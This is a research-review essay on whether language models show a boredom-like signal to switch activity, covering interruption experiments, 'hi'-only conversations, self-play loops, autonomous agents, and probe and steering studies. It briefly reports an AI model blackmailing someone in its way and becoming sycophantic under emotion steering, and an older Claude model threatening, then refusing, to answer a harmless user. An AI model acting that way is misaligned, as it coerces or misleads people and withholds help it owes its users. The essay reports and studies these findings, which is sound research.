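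If changing the subject every few minutes works as well as changing it when the conversation goes stale, an agent might not need to detect staleness. This would be a problem for functional theories of boredom, which explain boredom by the benefit of switching at the right time.

However, the monitor in this comparison triggered an interruption when the text jumped to a new meaning, when the model became certain after a period of uncertainty, or when the text returned to something from much earlier. Only the last suggests that the text may have gone stale, and a sudden jump is nearly the opposite of staleness. A boredom signal would work badly if it made people leave an activity just as it took an unexpected turn.

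Ono Filho's full system changed the subject after the text had stagnated three times in a row. On the main model, it scored about the same for surprise as a timer that interrupted every 150 tokens, although it changed the subject at most three times per text and the timer did so 30 times. On OLMo-2, it scored 3.60 and the timer 2.77. But the full system also removed most of the earlier text when it changed the subject. A timer that interrupted every 300 tokens and removed the earlier text scored 4.10 on OLMo-2, so the full system's advantage there may have had nothing to do with when it changed the subject.

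In another version, Claude Opus 5 read the latest text before each scheduled interruption and cancelled the interruption if the text was both surprising and coherent. This should have protected promising subjects, but it did no better than keeping every scheduled interruption. Opus cancelled only 13% of them, so the two schedules were nearly the same and the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

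### When a signal is worth having

A monitor can do better than a clock only if some subjects stay fresh longer than others. As an invented example, suppose a writer needs 50 tokens to get going on each subject, and everything after that is worthwhile until the subject goes stale. The table shows the share of worthwhile text with the best possible clock and with a monitor that detects staleness perfectly.

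| When subjects go stale | Best clock | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Always after 500 tokens | 90% | 90% |
| Half after 100 tokens, half after 900 | 50% | 90% |

In the first case, a clock set to 500 tokens always switches at the right time, so the monitor can't improve on it. In the second, a fast clock switches away from good subjects just after the writer has started on them, and a slow one stays on subjects that are already stale. The monitor switches when the current subject stops being worthwhile.

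Ono Filho's texts may have been closer to the first case. The base models had no task, and most of what they wrote became dull fairly soon. Changing the interval from 150 to 900 tokens made no detectable difference to how surprising the passages just after an interruption were. Surprise then declined unevenly over several hundred tokens. If the timing of an interruption matters that little, even a perfect monitor would have few chances to help. Averages can hide differences between subjects, though, and the uncertainty range for the monitor's result ran from 0.77 points worse than the clock's to 0.77 points better, so the study could have missed an advantage half as large as the effect of interrupting at all.

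The measure also favoured the clock, because rating the text just after a change of subject does little to show whether the previous subject should have ended. To measure the benefit of a switching signal, an experimenter would have to count the good subjects each method cut short and the stale passages it let continue.

The result therefore counts against this monitor more than against the value of a switching signal. It also comes from one independent researcher, who used ten opening sentences per comparison and mainly language models as judges. The one chat model that Ono Filho tested, a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters, also wrote more surprising text when interrupted, but it was continuing a document rather than taking part in a conversation.

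The clock's success weakens one kind of evidence for boredom in language models. If two chat models changed the subject every ten turns, they could be responding to a signal to switch or just have a habit of moving on after a certain length, and the transcript would look the same. Such switching is evidence of a signal only if it comes sooner when the conversation goes stale sooner.

An experimenter could test this with pairs of texts. In the first text of each pair, a monitor would insert a new subject when it detected repetition. The second text would receive the same subjects after the same numbers of tokens, whether or not it was repeating itself. A consistent advantage for the first text would then have to come from detecting staleness. The subjects should be new each time, so that the model can't learn the rotation, and some should be much richer than others, so that the right time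 to switch varies.

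## One model and a user who only says "hi"

The base models in the interruption experiments improved mainly when the software gave them a new subject. Claude Mythos Preview came up with its own subjects when a user repeatedly sent it only the word "hi", inventing stories and continuing them for dozens of turns. Of all the published behaviour of language models, this comes closest to what theories of boredom as a switching signal predict.

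### From confusion to serial fiction

According to Anthropic, these conversations follow a fairly consistent course. For about seven turns, Mythos Preview remarks on the repeated greeting and seems confused by it. It then starts a story, a series of facts, a newsletter or something similar, and makes it more and more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Many of the stories build towards a climax at a round number. The model also often tries to get the user to say something else, and writes that it would gladly answer any other message. Eventually its replies shrink to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

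In one story, eleven animals from a land called "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". In another, a tower gains a floor for every "hi", rises past Mars and Saturn, and then turns into a garden.

Much of this fits the theories. The model detects the monotony, since it writes about it. It can't leave, and after a delay it starts something new without anyone suggesting it. Elpidorou allows that people can relieve boredom by turning a dull activity into a game, and the model's behavior is a clear example. Asking the user for a different message goes further, because it would remove the source of the monotony if the user complied.

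The model also often invites another "hi", with lines such as "Say it. I'm ready." This fits the theory less well, because an agent tired of a greeting has no reason to ask for it, unless each greeting does something in the story, such as adding a floor to the tower. Anthropic doesn't report when the model asked for another "hi" and when it asked for a different message. If boredom causes the requests for a different message, most of them should come before the story starts or after it has gone stale.

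Some of the changes also follow a timetable. One conversation has a list of milestones, with a haiku at turn 15, a screenplay at turn 20 and "Transcendence" at turn 50. Changes planned by turn number are no evidence that the model responds to staleness. Some changes also add little that is new. The garden goes through 36 mornings, evenings and nights, with every reply ending "Still here." The conversation is looping even though the words change, and a signal based on learning progress should have ended the loop.

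The seven turns of confusion could be a boredom signal building up, or they could be the time the model needs to work out what the user is doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of users who open with "hi" are playing a game. A player follows one "hi" with another 95% of the time, and anyone else does so 30% of the time. Each further "hi" then multiplies the odds of a game by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the probability of a game is about 50% after five greetings and 91% after seven. A model that started a story only when the user was probably playing would do so at about the same point, without any boredom.

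An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling the model at the start that the user will only write "hi". If uncertainty caused the delay, the model should start the story at once. A signal that builds up with repetition would still need several turns, unless the model predicted the dullness, as Trudel and colleagues propose that people learn to do.

Anthropic studied these conversations "at scale" but doesn't say how many there were or what share followed the usual course. The account appears in a chapter of striking outputs that staff chose, and Mythos Preview itself wrote the summaries of most of the stories. The contents lists of Anthropic's June and September cards include no section on this test, so it's unclear whether newer models behave the same way.

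### Earlier Claude models

Anthropic also describes one-off conversations with four older models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent irritated replies, warned that it would stop responding if the user kept going, and then answered only "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 described the exchange as a rhythmic, meditative ritual and invited the user to move on at any time. Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the count rose, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

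Sonnet 3.5 behaved most like a bored person with no way out, although "[No response]" is still a response. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* makes the same point about Sonnet 4.5 in self-play, where the farewells shrank from paragraphs to single words, then to thumbs-up emoji and finally to "[No response]". Sonnet 4.5 was winding down a goodbye, whereas Sonnet 3.5 was carrying out a threat. Irritation also differs from boredom, since a person may object to someone wasting their time without finding the situation dull.

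Opus 3's reply suggests that the boredom signal was satisfied, as it is in human rituals. Opus 4 found something new to write about in the number of "hi" messages, which kept rising even though the message stayed the same.

There was only one conversation per model, so these reactions may not be typical. If they are, a switching signal can explain only part of them. Such a signal doesn't determine what a model does next, so whether it turns to parody or protest would have to depend on something else, most likely how Anthropic trained it.

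### Why novelty fades in self-play

The same model that wrote about Hi-topia usually ended its self-play conversations in circular talk about being unable to finish. It was inventive with the user who only said "hi", even though that input was duller than the input in self-play. The farewell loops therefore can't come from a general inability to notice repetition or start something new.

In self-play, a model's partner answers a goodbye with another goodbye. Maiti and colleagues observed that once their two base models started repeating, each kept producing text similar to its input. A user who only writes "hi", however, never returns the model's thanks or praises its poems, so only the model itself can amplify a slight leaning in its replies.

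The word itself may also matter. "Hi" opens a conversation, so a reply to it usually offers something to talk about, whereas "goodbye" closes one. Mythos Preview received a new greeting on every turn in this setting and a new goodbye on each turn late in the other. An experimenter could test how much this matters with a user who writes only "bye".

Copying also has different effects in the two transcripts. In a farewell loop, it makes another farewell more likely. In a "hi" conversation, the model's half of the transcript might contain the first twenty chapters of a serial, and the most probable continuation is chapter 21. The copying that keeps two models repeating a line could keep one model writing new chapters, because the pattern it copies includes change. If so, only the first departure from ordinary greetings needs a switching signal to explain it, and the next fifty turns of invention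 add little evidence for one.

An experimenter could test this by swapping the partners. In one experiment, a user who writes only "hi" would replace one of the instances in a farewell loop. In a second, another instance of Mythos Preview would join a story at chapter 20 and respond to each new chapter. If the model stops saying goodbye in the first experiment and the two instances drift into thanking each other in the second, the partner's text matters more than how monotonous the input is.

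### Entertainment, imitation and variety

The model may have learned to entertain during post-training, which rewards replies that people like. Someone who keeps writing "hi" without asking for anything may want amusement. This explains the increasingly spectacular replies and the invitations to say "hi" again better than boredom does. It explains the requests for a different message less well, although these could be attempts to find out what the user wants.

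The model might also be imitating games it has read about, since counting threads, running jokes and serial stories are common online. Anthropic's account of Sonnet 3.5 links to a public post on X, so later models may have trained on descriptions of this game. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw a similar influence when they let a small model choose its own tasks. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers, all common exercises in training data.

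Imitation explains what a model does more easily than it explains when the model starts. But the model could also have learned the timing from what people write about losing patience. Imitation would then be the source of a switching signal rather than an alternative to one. To reduce the influence of familiar games, an experimenter could replace "hi" with an unfamiliar message, such as a dull sentence about gravel, repeated each turn.

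A third possibility is that training discourages the model from repeating itself. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models present their answers, treats needless repetition as a fault, even when the wording changes. Its rubric covers repetition within one response, but a model that also avoided repetition across a conversation couldn't greet the user the same way ten times.

Such a habit is close to a switching signal, since it grows stronger and makes a change more likely as the model's own output becomes more repetitive. However, it wouldn't give the model a reason to ask the user for a different message. It also seems to require training rather than instructions, at least in small models, because the instruction Gumaan tested didn't reduce repetition even when the models ran freely.

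None of these explanations alone accounts for the contrast with self-play. A partner's messages also carry the user label, so a model trained to entertain users, or to avoid repeating itself to them, should do so in both settings. The boredom explanation has the same problem. The contrast therefore gives little reason to prefer any of the four, and is still more likely due to differences in what the partner sends.

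### Agents left alone

If Mythos Preview tells stories for the user's benefit, the variety should disappear when nobody is there. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues came close to testing this in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). They used agents, models that can act through software tools. They put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left them for 30 hours. Whenever an agent stopped, the software sent the same message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The instructions explained that this message was automatic.

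The agents stacked towers, bowled the rock at the cubes, tested the physics of throwing and laid out constellations on the ground. Sometimes they rested, answering the automatic message with a single dot. This suggests that variety doesn't require an audience, though the island offered far more to do than a stream of greetings does.

Each agent's instructions included the sentence "You get bored easily" and a warning against an endless loop of replies to the automatic message. When Cloos and colleagues removed both for five further agents, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But the shorter instructions also left out the explanation that the messages were automatic, so these agents may have treated them as coming from a person.

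An agent can do many different things without switching when an activity goes stale. One agent drew a figure with the cubes in 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it checked its notes and chose a shape it hadn't drawn before, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Notes like these prevent exact repeats but give the agent no reason to stop drawing. Nachkov and colleagues found that when their model didn't record a finished task, it set itself the same task again in the next run. The island and the agents' sessions also reset every hour, so the resets may explain some changes of activity.

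The results also depend on the model. Agents running GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their notes.

An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), also removed the island. It ran six models from four companies three times each. The agents had a memory, could message a human operator, and were told "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle was the input to the next.

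In seven runs, the agents built projects. In four, they ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their own next action, and in the other seven they developed philosophical ideas about their own nature. The agents built projects in all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, and turned to philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. Part of this consistency may come from the low temperature settings, which made the output less varied.

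Szeider doesn't report how often the agents changed project, and the examples show that a count would depend on what qualifies as a change. One o3 agent worked on ant-inspired algorithms for all ten cycles, moving from an outline to a new idea, then to code and a list of bugs. An Opus 4.1 agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems, a theory of consciousness, chaos theory and game theory, but it related nearly all of them to its own nature. At least one of its changes of subject came after the operator challenged its reasoning, so that change is poor evidence of an internal signal.

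According to Szeider, project-building agents moved to new domains when they reached "saturation". An agent with a switching signal should behave this way, but the study doesn't measure saturation or compare its timing with that of the moves. The software included a staleness detector, which compared the agent's reflections across cycles and sent an advisory note when their similarity passed 70%. It rarely sent one within ten cycles, so most runs probably never became repetitive enough to test whether an agent would switch.

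None of the agents wrote anything negative about their limited tools or their existence in separate cycles. This is also weak evidence about boredom, because the agents had plenty to do, and an agent can accept its tools while finding an activity tedious. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the agents' behaviour in general.

### When the replies shrink

The end of the "hi" conversations fits the boredom explanation least well. If a switching signal moved Mythos Preview from greetings to a story after seven turns, it should also move the model to something else after the story's climax, when the user is still sending "hi" and the model is again between goals. Instead, the model's replies shrink to almost nothing.

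After the model has spent dozens of turns trying to get a different message, its boredom may have given way to resignation, as Elpidorou suggests can happen when escape is impossible. If so, its requests for a different message should become rarer before its replies get shorter, which someone could check in the existing transcripts.

The shrinking could also be part of the story. One of Mythos Preview's summaries describes a ceremony at turn 49, after which the entries "deliberately" become quieter and shorter. Stories often end with a quiet epilogue. But the model wrote this summary from the finished transcript, so "deliberately" is weak evidence that it planned the change.

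Copying could also explain why the replies shrink. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time, and finds that their loops grow out of words they are already using. The dominant word becomes more frequent before the loop starts and keeps becoming more frequent afterwards. The more times the experimenters inserted the unrelated word "purple", the more often the models said it. If Mythos Preview's replies shrink for the same reason, "hi" and single emoji should gradually become more common in them before the collapse. The user's greetings can't be the whole cause, since they filled the user's half of the transcript from the start. A few short replies after the climax may have given the model a new pattern to copy.

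The length of the transcript itself may also contribute. Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets because their agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even with a whole island to explore. The resets helped, but the cause is unclear because clearing the transcript removes both the repeated text that a model might copy and the record it would need to compute staleness.

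An experimenter could separate the effects of length and monotony by comparing the "hi" user with one who sends a different short remark on each of 150 turns. If the model's replies shrink equally in both conversations, length is the likely cause. If they shrink only with "hi", monotony matters, and the experimenter would still have to find out whether it shortens replies through copying or through something more like resignation.

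## Looking inside models for a state that works like boredom

A model with no signal to switch can write the same transcript as a model in which copying earlier text overrides that signal. But the second model should have some internal activity that increases as the conversation gets more repetitive, and the first should not.

### Probes and steering

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, an experimenter records activations for two contrasting sets of texts, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, can serve as a probe. If h stands for the activations at some token, the probe score is

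score = h · v,

which rises as the activations move towards the first set.

A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this. While the model is writing, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to its activations,

h → h + αv,

and compares the output for positive and negative values of α.

A model can represent boredom without having a state that works like boredom. To continue a story about a pupil watching the clock, it has to represent the pupil's boredom, but that doesn't make it more likely to abandon the story. A state that works like boredom has to respond to staleness in what the model itself is doing and affect what it does next.

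A switching signal therefore has to rise with repetition, rise before a change of subject, and alter how often the model switches when it is artificially raised or lowered. Rising with repetition is not enough, because the model's tendency to copy also rises with repetition, and strengthening that tendency would make switching rarer. Duan and colleagues' classifier for loops provides evidence only about the link with repetition.

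Researchers have tested something like the other two criteria on changes of language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examines models that unexpectedly slip into Chinese partway through an answer. In all five models tested, an internal feature for Chinese rose over the tokens before the slip. Subtracting it just beforehand made slips rarer, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. However, this feature represents the language the model switches to, whereas a switching signal should rise before changes to many different subjects.

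### From bored to interested

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built a probe for boredom in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 24 neutral questions, such as how roasting changes the flavour of coffee, once when told to be a bored assistant and once when told to be an interested one. They took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, scaled so that a few highly variable values couldn't dominate, as the direction from bored to interested.

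The probe passed several checks. On 40 new texts, the average scores for bored and interested writing were 1.7 to 2.6 standard deviations apart, though the researchers chose the layer that separated these texts best, which somewhat inflates the gap. They also steered pairs of responses in opposite directions and asked another model which sounded more interested. At the strongest setting, it picked the intended response in 16 to 20 of 20 pairs, depending on the steered model. Telling the models mid-conversation to sound bored or interested clearly shifted the score in seven of the eight.

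A low probe score may partly reflect terse writing, because the bored instructions asked for minimal answers with little detail. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that their probes might track the emotion a text expresses rather than a state independent of the conversation.

They then recorded 100 ten-turn conversations per model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Between the first turn and the tenth, the score fell towards bored by half a standard deviation on average. It fell in seven models and rose in Qwen 2.5 7B. The fall was steepest right after the first turn but continued in later turns.

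A growing signal would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The simulated user was told to vary its messages and keep adding details, so the conversations weren't obviously going stale. Readings from the happiness and focus probes fell too, which suggests that the answers may just have become plainer. Some topics, such as insurance claim forms, were meant to be boring, but a dull topic is different from a conversation that has become repetitive. To test the first criterion, the researchers would have needed a second user who kept making the same request.

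### What happens when someone asks

While the probe scores moved towards bored, the models' average rating of their own interest rose over the conversation by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Martorell and Bianchi asked for a rating after each response, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns. The ratings had almost no relation to the probe scores for the responses the models had just written.

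The rating did track the probe's score when the model answered, but asking for the rating had already moved that score about five standard deviations towards bored. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. Both questions called for a number with no explanation, which is close to how the bored assistant had been told to write, so the format may have caused the shift.

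If an experiment interrupts a loop to ask whether the model would rather continue, the answer may reflect a state that the question produced. An experimenter should measure the model's internal state before asking, then resume the conversation from a copy without the question.

Steering from bored to interested raised the models' ratings by 0.9 points on average. Steering in an arbitrary direction can also change a rating, so in two of the models the researchers compared their four probes with 20 random directions. Only four of the eight probe effects were larger than every random one.

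The study therefore provides a plausible measure of boredom but doesn't show that boredom is a signal to switch. It didn't vary repetition. Steering changed tone and ratings, but the study didn't count changes of subject. Such a count would have meant little, because the simulated user had instructions to stay on topic and never end the conversation.

### A signal for changing approach

The strongest evidence on the second and third criteria comes from a state with a different trigger. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside the open model Qwen3-8B for an internal estimate of whether its current approach would succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt was right. In the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they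 subtracted the average activations before the point where the text satisfied the rule from the average activations after it.

On problems from a mathematics contest, the score along this direction dropped sharply just before the model wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and reconsidered. The model backtracked more often when steered towards low scores and less often when steered towards high ones. So a state inside a language model can precede a change of approach and affect how often such changes happen.

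But an activity can become boring even while it succeeds. A model that thanks its partner and gets warm thanks back may have every sign that it is on the right track, so its score could stay high throughout a farewell loop. Jiang and colleagues didn't test how the score responds to repetition.

Post-training might even raise the score during such a loop. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used preference training to make 50 copies of the model favour particular words, such as "grapefruit". The favoured word scored highest among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When 20 of these models had to use their favoured word when naming parts of a program, they also wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered towards confidence. If training for warmth does the same for gracious phrases, every "thank you" could make a model more inclined to carry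 on. The model would then still have a signal to switch, but it would be satisfied or outweighed.

A stronger push to change approach can also create a loop. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a similar direction that Han and colleagues found by training a model to navigate a maze. Steering the model towards the end associated with failure made it repeatedly interrupt its own reasoning to announce a mistake and start again. Williams considers whether this direction represents the value of persisting compared with switching, but concludes that this needs more evidence. An experimenter who counted every "wait" as a switch would rate this model as extremely flexible, even though it made no progress.

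### Emotion concepts

Anthropic's 2026 research on emotions shows why probe readings need careful interpretation. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each. Steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way, and steering towards "loving" made it more sycophantic. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a simple scale from good to bad emotions doesn't explain these effects.

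The same directions represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. A boredom score during self-play could therefore reflect the partner's state rather than the model's own. One control would be a lively conversation in which the user complains of being bored at work. If the score rises as much there as in a repetitive conversation, it tracks talk of boredom rather than repetition.

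*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's emotion representations change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals. A signal to switch could work without changing attention or decision speed, but it would have to change motivation. Williams finds the evidence on motivation thin, because researchers have mostly measured effects on what models write, not whether models seek more or less of what is happening to them.

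Ren and colleagues, in a study that Williams reviews, came closer by giving models a command to end the conversation. Models tended to leave the kinds of conversation they would later report as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than others. Williams points out that a model might both leave and report unhappiness because it had learned that a request was inappropriate. Ren and colleagues also didn't steer the models to test whether an internal state caused the exits.

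Gilg and colleagues did steer models as they chose between tasks. According to Williams, steering could make Gemma 3 27B pick a task it would not otherwise have chosen, but it had no effect in a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. The third criterion covers lowering a state as well as raising it because a state that can force a switch when amplified may have little to do with the switches a model normally makes.

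### Reported motivation and choice

A model's ratings might predict what it does even if they don't describe its internal state. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models rated repetitive or exhausting tasks lower than most. When asked to count to a billion, one model gave the explanation "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature".

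The ratings predicted choices made in separate sessions. Nahum and colleagues offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points out of 100 higher than the other. Ratings also predicted effort, as judged by another language model, but the correlation was 0.31, so they accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. Some of that correlation may come from feasibility, since a model can't finish a task like counting to a billion and probably won't look engaged while failing at it.

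Telling a model that a task was futile lowered its rating, its effort and the chance that it would choose the task. Offering a $1,000 reward raised the ratings, but incentives and encouragement didn't reliably increase effort.

These results are consistent with the models having learned to predict which activities will be dull, an ability that Trudel and colleagues include in their theory. They don't show a signal that grows during an activity, because the models gave their first ratings before starting and their last after a single attempt. An experimenter could have a model do the same task 20 times and offer an alternative after each round. If the model chose the alternative more often in later rounds, that would be better evidence of boredom than a low rating at the start. The study also didn't measure activations, so it can't show whether any internal state meets the three criteria.

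### Measuring the state during a loop

None of these studies measured a candidate state while two models were stuck in a self-play loop. Measuring one could distinguish between explanations that look the same in a transcript, if the experimenter also tried to end the loop. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | State during the loop | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
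| No signal, and no detector | Stays flat, as it does in other repetitive conversations | There is no state to raise |
| A detector with no effect on behaviour | Rises | Raising it further changes nothing |
| Blocked signal | Rises | The model leaves when it gets an exit or a new subject |
| Outweighed signal | Rises | Raising it further, or rewording the earlier messages, ends the loop |
| Satisfied signal | Stays low, but rises during repetition that doesn't engage the model | Making the exchange less engaging raises it |

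A probe reading that rises during a farewell loop would be more informative than one that stays flat. A flat reading could mean that the model has no signal or that the experimenter picked the wrong direction. Before a flat reading could count as much evidence against a signal, the probe would have to work somewhere else, for example by rising when a user repeats a sentence about gravel and the model eventually changes the subject.

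OLMo would be a good model to start with because its weights are public and some of its checkpoints fall into word-for-word loops. The experimenter could build the probe from pairs of conversations with the same length and tone, one repeating itself and the other developing, instead of telling the model to act bored. The probe would then be less likely to measure terse writing. To test the second criterion, the experimenter would compare conversations that are about to change subject with equally repetitive ones that are about to continue on the same subject.

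It would also help to record how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that models, especially smaller ones, may use when uncertain. A state that rises as a loop begins could therefore be uncertainty, which might cause the repetition rather than respond to it.

Steering also needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction can stop the repetition by garbling the text. The experimenter should compare steering along the probe's direction with steering equally hard along random directions, and count a switch only if the model goes on to write coherently about something else.
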